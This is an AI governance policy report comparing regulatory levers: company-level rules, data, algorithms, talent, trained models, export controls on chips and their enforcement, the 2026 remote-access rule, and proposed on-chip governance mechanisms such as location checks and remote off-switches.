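### Regulating the company

If individual models are hard to classify, a government could regulate the companies that make them. Ball thinks "the model" is a poor unit for regulation because the frontier moves quickly and developers update their models almost weekly. A fixed threshold will also eventually cover smaller companies that can't afford to comply. Ball would regulate frontier companies as a whole, including their internal models, research practices and security. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan developed the idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), where they suggest a company's spending on AI research and development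 as a possible trigger for regulation.

Regulating companies based on their research spending would fix several of the problems with compute thresholds. A company that spends billions on research would remain covered even if it trained a very efficient model, applied more reinforcement learning or used an unreleased model internally. It also couldn't escape regulation by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

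American states have adopted part of the approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

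A company with that much audited revenue is easy to find and to measure, but commercial success is an indirect sign of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product, and a secret government laboratory has no revenue.

Research spending corresponds better to what a company is trying to build, but it is harder to measure. Large technology companies would have to decide which salaries and chips count as frontier research, and they would have an obvious reason to define it narrowly.

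| Trigger | What an authority would check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip records and declared model size | Efficient frontier models, heavy inference, specialised tools |
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Rich companies without products, state laboratories |
| Research spending | Accounts and a definition of frontier research | Research that a company reclassifies or outsources, cheap specialised tools |

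Companies do less well on excludability because a regulator can't withhold them from someone as it could other inputs, although a government can fine companies on its own territory or order them to stop. It has much less power over a foreign developer with no local business, and may have to restrict that developer's chips instead. Frontier companies are few enough to supervise, but they don't depend on one another the way chip designers depend on TSMC, so if one closes, its competitors carry on.

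Lawmakers have also found it hard to define a frontier company without mentioning its models. The New York and California laws apply only to developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose models were each trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier developer in California.

SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, shows how the compute threshold can undo the advantage of regulating companies. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), the bill would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. It would cap the share of compute these developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research.

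Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they object that the waiting period exempts models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. They think a new model just below that limit could already outperform the older, larger models a company would still be allowed to use.

Whether this is true depends on the rate of algorithmic progress and the length of the wait, which the bill does not yet specify. With sixfold gains a year and a six-month wait, a new model that took 10^25 operations would match an older one that took about 2.4 × 10^25. With 60-fold gains, it would match one that took 7.7 × 10^25. The exemption would make little difference to a company whose best older model took 3 × 10^26 operations. But it could defeat the purpose of the wait for a company that is as efficient as Anthropic says it is, and some of whose 2026 models took considerably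 fewer than 10^26 operations.

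## Data, algorithms, talent and trained models under the same criteria

If one company needs far less compute than another to train an equally capable model, the difference must come from its data, algorithms or researchers. A regulator might therefore want to act on one of those, or the finished model. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues rated them all on the same four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained models |
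|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Adding up the ratings is crude, but it shows how wrong they would have to be for compute to lose first place. With three points for "high", two for "medium" and one for "low", compute scores 12, talent and trained models 7 each, and data and algorithms 6 each. If all of compute's ratings were lowered to "medium", it would still lead with 8. If concentration, which partly duplicates the other properties, were also left out, compute would score 6, data and talent 5 each, and algorithms and trained models 4 each. Compute's lead is therefore more reliable than the individual ratings, several of which are doubtful.

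### Data

Data deserves its "low" rating for detectability because the text used to train a large model can fit on a few large hard drives. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V3 take up about 59 terabytes. Supply-chain concentration is also low because the text comes from millions of websites and no company controls the supply.

The excludability rating is harder to explain. The paper's text describes published data as a "digital public good" with low excludability, but the table rates data "medium". Private data could account for the difference, since a hospital can withhold its patient records and an AI company can withhold the examples it pays experts to write. If half of all useful data is easy to withhold and the other half almost impossible, "medium" is a fair average but an inaccurate rating for either half.

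The "medium" rating for quantifiability also combines the number of tokens, which developers can count, with the data's content and quality, which CeSIA points out are much harder to assess. Even the count depends on how a developer's software splits words into tokens.

The case for regulating data anyway is that it determines what a model learns. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. The paper also compares two models that mark out objects in pictures. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is good evidence that a specialised model can beat a much larger general one at the specialised task, but it is little evidence of whether an authority could have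 controlled the data that UniLSeg learned from.

Their legal argument is more useful to a regulator. Many countries already restrict personal information, classified documents and images of child sexual abuse, so lawmakers could extend those rules to AI training without defining a "frontier model". A developer that removes this material before training also prevents the model from learning it, whereas safety training tries to suppress what the model has already learned.

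Removing everything dangerous is difficult, however. People can't read trillions of tokens, so developers filter the data with lists of banned words and websites, or with other AI models. If a filter caught 99% of 10,000 dangerous documents, 100 would remain. These would be a negligible share of the data, but Gupta and colleagues warn that large models are especially likely to memorise unusual or duplicated items. A model can also combine harmless facts into something dangerous, or use a document that somebody gives it after training.

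Data can also be copied, so an authority that orders a company to delete a dataset can't tell whether an employee has kept it on a drive at home. Synthetic data reduces the need for the original, and a developer may be able to produce it without stealing anything. If the model that generates it is a commercial service, any customer can collect its answers, though the contract may forbid using them for training.

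Data rules are therefore most likely to work for material that is rare, dangerous and still held by only a few people, such as unpublished experiments on making a virus more transmissible. A laboratory that holds the only copy can refuse to share it. Material that is already public is harder to control. Evo 2's developers left human viruses out of its training data, but anyone with the published genomes could train a copy of the model on them.

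### Algorithms

An algorithm is even easier to hide than a dataset because a researcher can memorize its main idea. Sastry and colleagues also rate algorithms "low" on excludability, citing the US government's failure to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, an algorithm that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. *Scientific American* described it that August, and the inventors offered to post a technical report to anyone who sent them a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), a history of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine. Any recipient with a photocopier could then make copies for others.

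The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had reason to dislike this. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional engineering society that presenting papers on encryption might break arms export law. His warning concerned a Stanford group's work, not RSA. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The society held its symposium as planned, and Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented his students' papers himself to protect the students from possible prosecution.

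The government took more formal steps against other inventions. The US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It imposed a similar order on three engineers who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, it withdrew both orders in 1978. The NSA's director also sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival".

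In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that publishing the likely results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. The NSF funded both projects, on condition that the researchers report anything that might need to be classified. The one-sentence example in Sastry and colleagues therefore summarizes a series of warnings, orders and negotiations over cryptography, few of which concerned RSA itself. The example still supports their rating, because none of these measures kept the main ideas secret.

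Voluntary review worked better for a while. Researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and by 1982 it had read about 46 and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The system collapsed after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein attributes its early success partly to the small size of the field, which had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. AI conferences now accept thousands of papers.

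The NSA could not even recognise the most important idea in advance. It approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA, because his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". An official who reviews AI research would have the same difficulty. The Transformer's importance is clear now, but a 2016 proposal to study better translation software would hardly have looked like a matter of national security.

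The agency had more influence over which methods people used. It wanted shorter keys in the national encryption standard, and IBM, the designer, agreed to cut them from 64 bits to 56, leaving code-breakers 1/256 as many keys to try. Export controls on encryption products later slowed the spread of encryption even within the United States. So a government can sometimes control products that use an algorithm after it has lost control of the algorithm.

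More control would probably not have been desirable. The NSA's former director told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared. He had also come to think that the United States needed strong civilian encryption to protect its companies from theft.

Secrecy is more effective when companies choose it than when governments order it. Sastry and colleagues expected AI companies to disclose less about their algorithms, and noted that OpenAI had revealed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. A secret training method is excludable just as a private dataset is, so it seems inconsistent to rate the excludability of data "medium" and that of algorithms "low". One possible reason is that competitors can discover an algorithm independently but have to copy a dataset. But this secrecy gives the company control over access, and a regulator can use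 that control only if the company cooperates.

The "medium" rating for quantifiability looks too high. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to 60-fold a year, and developers usually have to test a new method to learn how much it helps.

### Talent

Governments can find many AI researchers through their papers and employers, but they can't see what a researcher knows. Attempts to measure that knowledge are not very helpful. For example, a scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The index favours older researchers and some fields over others, and an engineer who has made an important discovery inside a company but never published scores zero. Sastry and colleagues rate the quantifiability of talent as "low", which seems right.

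The "medium" rating for talent's excludability depends heavily on what a free country allows its government to do. The government may seize illegally exported chips, but it can't confiscate expertise, and freedom of association protects a researcher's choice of colleagues. Sastry and colleagues consider these limits proper, and the exceptions they mention are subsidies for education and research, and decisions about student and work visas.

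Visas are much better for attracting talent than for denying it to a rival, because they control where somebody works but not whether that person works on AI. If the United States refuses to sell 100 chips to a foreign company, the company has 100 fewer chips, but 100 researchers who are refused visas keep their skills and may take them to a laboratory in Toronto or Beijing.

Export law gives the US government a second way to restrict foreign researchers. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a model were controlled, its developer might need a licence before some employees could work on it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model and make it hard for American companies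 to recruit abroad.

Researchers can also do some of the governing themselves. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a contract with the US military, after its employees protested. In a 2019 survey, a considerable number of AI researchers said they would probably join similar protests if asked to work on projects they objected to. This gives skilled people influence over their employers, but a regulator can't rely on it because those people may object to the regulator's projects too.

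AI may also replace some talent with compute. When a company has AI agents run its experiments, it needs chips for work that employees used to do. An authority could count those chips more easily than judge the employees' skill, but it would still have to find out what the agents were doing.

### Electricity

Electricity, which is not in the table, could be another candidate because data centres need so much of it. CeSIA calls energy use the most reliable sign of a large training run and treats it as something to monitor rather than restrict.

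Electricity would be a quantifiable target for regulation, since utilities already meter it. It would be less excludable, because although a government can order a utility to disconnect a data centre on its territory, the owner may have its own generators, as xAI did at its first Colossus site in Memphis. Electricity also has many suppliers worldwide, and AI developers use the same electricity as other industrial users, such as aluminium smelters.

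A limit in megawatts would allow more computing as chips became more efficient. If performance per watt kept improving at its recent rate of about 34% a year, a data centre limited to 100 MW could do more than four times as much computing after five years (1.34^5 ≈ 4.3). Electricity is more useful as evidence of how much compute somebody has than as a substitute for regulating chips.

### Trained models

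Trained models are hard to detect because they are files. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Their supply is concentrated because only a few dozen organisations work at the frontier, and fewer lead it.

Trained models rate "medium" for excludability because it depends on who has the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers send questions over a network, so the developer can close an account or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, people download the weights and run the model themselves, and the developer cannot take back their copies.

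On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful hosted models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

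David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

About two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls nearly three weeks after the original order, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

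The order shows that a government can make a hosted model unavailable quickly. But excludability means keeping out only chosen people, and the attempt to exclude foreigners also excluded every American customer. It was easier to admit a short list of approved organisations than to identify millions of people who were not allowed in. Other hosted models could have the same problem until their developers check customers' identities much more carefully.

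People excluded from one model may also be able to get similar capabilities from another. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Export controllers have long faced this problem with foreign suppliers, but in this case one of the alternative suppliers, OpenAI, was American. A government that wants to withhold a capability has to restrict every company that offers it.

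The legal basis was also uncertain. Export rules already covered software, source code and unpublished technical data, as Tech Policy Press points out in *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Model weights fit these categories best. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model. The kind of letter Commerce sent was not new, but Just Security, a legal forum, called the order's breadth unprecedented.

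On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the government reportedly approved a general release. An executive order of 2 June had said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the government was still licensing models in practice, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes giving any president this much unchecked power, but accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) adds that the government had still not published its framework for reviewing new models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers.

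The White House's AI framework asks developers of the most capable closed models to submit them for testing before release but exempts open-weight models from American companies, according to people who described part of it to *The Wall Street Journal* (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). In terms of excludability, this is backwards, because a developer can still withdraw a hosted model if testers miss a danger, but can't keep an open-weight model from anyone once it is published.

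One reason for the exemption is that open models that lag behind the frontier add less new danger. Another is that American restrictions would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model. Restricting publication also raises a question of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but would build protections for speech into any licensing system anyway. Even if these arguments justify exempting open models from government review, the weights remain just as hard to recall once published.

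### Which ratings should change

The events of 2025 and 2026 support several changes to the 2024 table. The revised ratings below are this report's own judgment, and Sastry and colleagues have not endorsed them.

| Input or output | Property | 2024 rating | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Detectability | High | High for large sites, low for the work the chips do |
| Compute | Excludability | High | High for new chips, medium for chips already abroad |
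| Data | Excludability | Medium | High for private data, low for published data |
| Algorithms | Excludability | Low | Medium for secret methods, low for published ones |
| Algorithms | Quantifiability | Medium | Low |
| Trained models | Excludability | Medium | High for switching off a hosted model, medium for excluding chosen users, low for released weights |

Most of the changes split a rating in two, because the original combines cases that a regulator would have to treat differently. Only the rating for the quantifiability of algorithms is simply lowered. The ratings for talent stay the same, although they may eventually matter less as research work shifts from people to AI agents.

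The quantifiability of trained models is the hardest rating to settle, but "low" still seems right for a rule that has to say in advance which models are too dangerous to release. The people who described the American framework to *The Wall Street Journal* expected companies and the White House to interpret "state-of-the-art" differently, and Anthropic and the government could not agree on how dangerous Fable was even after somebody had demonstrated the problem. The argument for "medium" is that developers and outside researchers now have many more tests of what models can do than in 2024, and the framework reportedly relies on cybersecurity benchmarks to decide which models need review.

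## Enforcing rules on chips and computing services

Even if chips are easy to find and count, a company can still obtain ones it isn't allowed to have if nobody is checking. A rule also needs a law that authorises it, inspectors, help from foreign governments, penalties that exceed the profits from cheating, and officials willing to impose them. American export controls are the best test of whether a government can meet these requirements, because the United States has spent four years enforcing the controls against a rival with strong reasons to evade them.

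### The controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the agency's first controls on AI chips for China, released on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the early rules because Chinese companies could work around the technical limits better than expected. Developers could use many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones, which was inefficient but effective. The rules allowed the sale of these weaker chips, so more inspectors would not have solved this problem. In September 2023, Huawei also released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at the much less advanced 14 to 16 nanometres.

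Since 2025 the US government has loosened some controls and tightened others. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. A month later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

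The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. Officials now review licence applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, they presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips. The H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its processing performance is more than three times the threshold of 4,800 at which the main controls began to apply in 2023.

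The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the H200 policy creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder. One reason is that an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer strong evidence of a violation by itself, because an investigator also has to find out whether that chip arrived under a licence.

### How many chips get through

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were H100s, 10,000 would fill a single site of about 10 megawatts, while 140,000 would provide well over one and a half times the computing capacity that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The range is therefore too wide to show whether export controls mostly work or let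 large numbers of chips through.

The range is wide because nobody can observe the total. Analysts can add up the cases that investigators and journalists have found, but this figure is probably too low because it leaves out shipments that nobody noticed. They can also subtract the chips with known owners from the number produced, as Koopmanschap and Barten did, but the result is probably too high because it includes chips that belong to law-abiding companies nobody has identified.

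Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of the smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in one of the largest cases up to then. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024.

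The Bureau of Industry and Security has limited resources for enforcing export controls. Its budget was about $191 million in 2024, and according to the CNAS report it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. CEPA's *The US Goes All In on China Chip Controls* (2023) warned that export controls are hard to enforce without proper resources and that Congress would probably refuse to increase the agency's budget.

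The number of inspectors matters because even a heavy penalty deters little if the authority rarely catches anyone. The maximum civil fine for an export violation is usually twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a trader can make a $5 million profit on a $10 million shipment. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $2 million (10% of $20 million), so the shipment still looks worthwhile. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 25%. Criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison change this calculation for people within reach of American courts, but much less for those who stay abroad.

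### An investigation that took two years

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The case shows that an authority can know about a suspected violation and still be slow to act. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Bureau's annual budget was less than 2% of that amount.

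ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the government's account of its investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Nvidia had by then been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months.

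In this case the government had the legal power, some evidence and a cooperative foreign police force. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If that was the reason, more inspectors would not have prevented the delay.

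Foreign governments will usually help to enforce American export controls only where their own law covers the same conduct. In this case, Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and false declarations break Singapore's own law.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its most ambitious rule so far, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. Under its text, the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, although some news reports said that it took effect immediately. Existing data centres have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. This grace period does not apply to new exports. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day allowance for some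 shipments already on their way.

Each main part of the rule tries to restore one or more of the criteria that chips had partly lost in practice.

| Part of the rule | Criterion it tries to restore | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to companies based in China and other listed places | Excludability of rented compute | Data centres knowing who their customers are |
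| Licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Detectability and excludability of chips after sale | Officials with time to check applications |
| Monthly reports in place of those licences when the buyer has its headquarters in the United States | Detectability | Accurate reports |
| Stricter checks by chip factories and packaging companies | Supply-chain concentration | Cooperation from companies such as TSMC |

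A cluster at the threshold for the data-centre licence, equivalent to about 760 H100s, draws only about 1 MW, so outsiders are unlikely to notice it. Running continuously at 30% of peak speed, it would take about eight and a half months to perform 10^25 operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover fairly modest training runs, but American officials will seldom be able to check compliance from satellite images and will depend on the companies' own records.

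The Bureau counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting its chips between two buildings. The Bureau still has to find out which sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible advice, but it means the threshold will influence how companies arrange their data centres, as earlier limits influenced how Nvidia designed its chips.

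The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" may be awkward to enforce. Data centres need no licence for these systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. The Bureau says they don't pose the same threat to national security. But they run on the same chips as language models, so an inspector checking the exemption has to establish what the chips are doing, which is the hardest thing about compute for a regulator to detect.

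The Bureau is concerned about a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five named countries, meaning that chips may be passed on to buyers who could not have obtained a licence. A licence application tells officials who the buyer is and where the chips are going before they are shipped. This makes diversion easier to trace, but applying for licences also burdens every honest buyer in countries with a combined population of over 600 million.

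American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can avoid that burden in the five countries if the exporter files the monthly reports. This makes some sense for enforcement, because the government can fine a company in Seattle more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur. The exemption also gives the largest cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. It covers only the country licences, so an American company that wants to serve large Chinese customers from Malaysia is still subject to the separate rule on data centres.

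Under the rule, the Bureau may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or lower their status in the export-control system. This threat has some force because Singapore and Malaysia have a lot to lose. But their governments may be less willing to share information with a country that is threatening them.

Officials will review applications for the data-centre licence case by case and could approve most of them or almost none without changing the rule, so whether it works will depend heavily on their decisions. It is also unclear how committed the Bureau is to the rule, which it says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule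 that was not written by BIS."

Rhodium Group doubts that US policy will be consistently strict or consistently commercial. It expects a "muddled path" because the government fears Chinese retaliation and the people with influence in the White House keep changing. It also argues that the government has to stop smuggling and unregulated renting whether it wants to deny China compute or sell it on US terms, since nobody will accept those terms if there is an easier way to get the chips.

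### Is it legal?

American export law covers goods, software and technology, and the Bureau had long held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, which made rented compute legally difficult to regulate. The November rule avoids this problem by attaching the licence to the chips rather than to the service.

Chips already abroad are a harder case. American regulations treat a change in how a controlled item is used as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. So a Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully may need an American licence before it accepts a large Chinese customer. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the company had no part in the original export. The firm also considers some of the Bureau's claims about earlier deals of this kind contestable, so a data-centre operator facing a penalty for one may well challenge it.

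A court challenge to the rule would not be easy to win. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first asking for public comments. The same act exempts export controls from most of the court review that other federal rules face. A challenger would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its powers under the act or violated the Constitution.

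Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill still needs the president's signature and the approval of the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats are backing a version. The bill matters even after the November rule, because that rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad and so appears to miss chips that never leave the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is meant to bring some foreign access to computers inside the United States under export control. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, likewise concludes that the rule narrows the Bureau's old position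 on cloud computing without entirely reversing it.

Other rules on compute have rested on different laws. The 2023 executive order that required companies to report large training runs and clusters relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence. Critics thought this stretched the law too far, but Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question. The European Union's threshold for training compute has a firmer legal basis because the legislature wrote it into the AI Act itself.

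Chip controls also face a trade-law challenge from China, which filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that the organisation is not the place to settle questions of national security. The organisation's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so even a ruling for China would be unlikely to change American policy.

### Building enforcement into chips

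If inspectors are scarce and foreign governments don't always cooperate, a regulator might prefer chips that help to enforce the rules themselves. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, examines 20 mechanisms that people have proposed for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale:

- "currently deployable" means that working systems or functional prototypes exist;
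- "near-term" means that engineers still have work to do but need no fundamental research;
- "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype;
- "speculative" means that nobody has a clear way to build it.

Ansari rates four mechanisms as fully deployable now: cloud companies' billing records, on-site inspections, cloud companies' power to refuse customers, and export controls. Five others are deployable in some form, such as measuring a building's power use or looking for suspicious patterns in trade data. Ansari's summary table lists only eight of these nine because it omits controls on chipmaking equipment. Most of the nine are things that governments and companies already do, and none is built into a chip.

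| Mechanism in or on the chip | Ansari's rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Location check using existing security features | Near-term | Somebody might fake the response |
| Tamper-resistant counter of operations | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Off-switch that needs a renewed licence | Requires R&D | Security, and the danger of abuse |
| Limit on links between chips | Speculative | Better methods of training over slow connections |
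| Approval of a training run by several parties | Speculative | Nobody has worked out who would hold the keys |

Location checks are the closest to being ready. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Suppose a server in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore. A slow answer proves much less, because network delays might explain it.

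Ansari cites an estimate that a system for checking chips' locations would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key for this check. At that price, the system seems well worth trying, even if determined opponents could sometimes defeat it. But it would only help against diversion, since a chip that stays in Malaysia would pass the check even if its user were renting it from Shanghai.

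Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them, according to ABC News. This was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, and none of the main parts of the November rule requires a location check.

A regulator would learn more from a chip that reported its own use. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that would run down as the chip worked. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another proposal would put a single supervising processor in a sealed case with the chip. One processor would be easier to protect, but the whole scheme would depend on it.

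The same hardware could stop a chip from working. Under one scheme, a chip whose licence had expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would be about as useful as one of 100. The owner would need a new licence from the authority to restore full performance.

It is hard to secure any of this against an owner with physical access to the chip. Intel built protected areas into its processors for years, and researchers repeatedly found ways to break into them. Ansari doesn't think governments should expect tamper-proof chips. Inspectors could instead rely on chips that clearly show when someone has tampered with them, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That standard is reasonable where inspectors can visit, but it is little use for a diverted chip in a building they can't enter.

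The objection about abuse is at least as serious. Whoever could withhold licences could shut down data centres worldwide. A government might do so in a trade dispute, or someone who stole the right keys might do so for money. Ansari describes the main objection to remote shutdown as political, since many countries would not accept one government having this power over their computers. Several governments could share the power, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would do so, and a government that opposed every shutdown could make the system useless.

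Even the suspicion that a chip has a kill switch can affect its sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. If the law required Nvidia to install them, Huawei would have a strong selling point outside China as well.

Usage meters may also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Even if the work had begun in April 2026, it would finish in late 2031 at the earliest and possibly not until 2034. Epoch AI's forecast that Chinese chip manufacturing will stay well behind TSMC's extends only to about the end of the decade, so by the time the meters are in use, a few friendly companies might no longer make nearly all the world's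 best chips.

### Agreements between rivals

A country can impose export controls without the target's consent, but an agreement to limit AI development needs the consent of everyone it binds. The United States and China would each have to accept limits on their own companies, let the other check compliance, and believe that they would notice the other's cheating in time.

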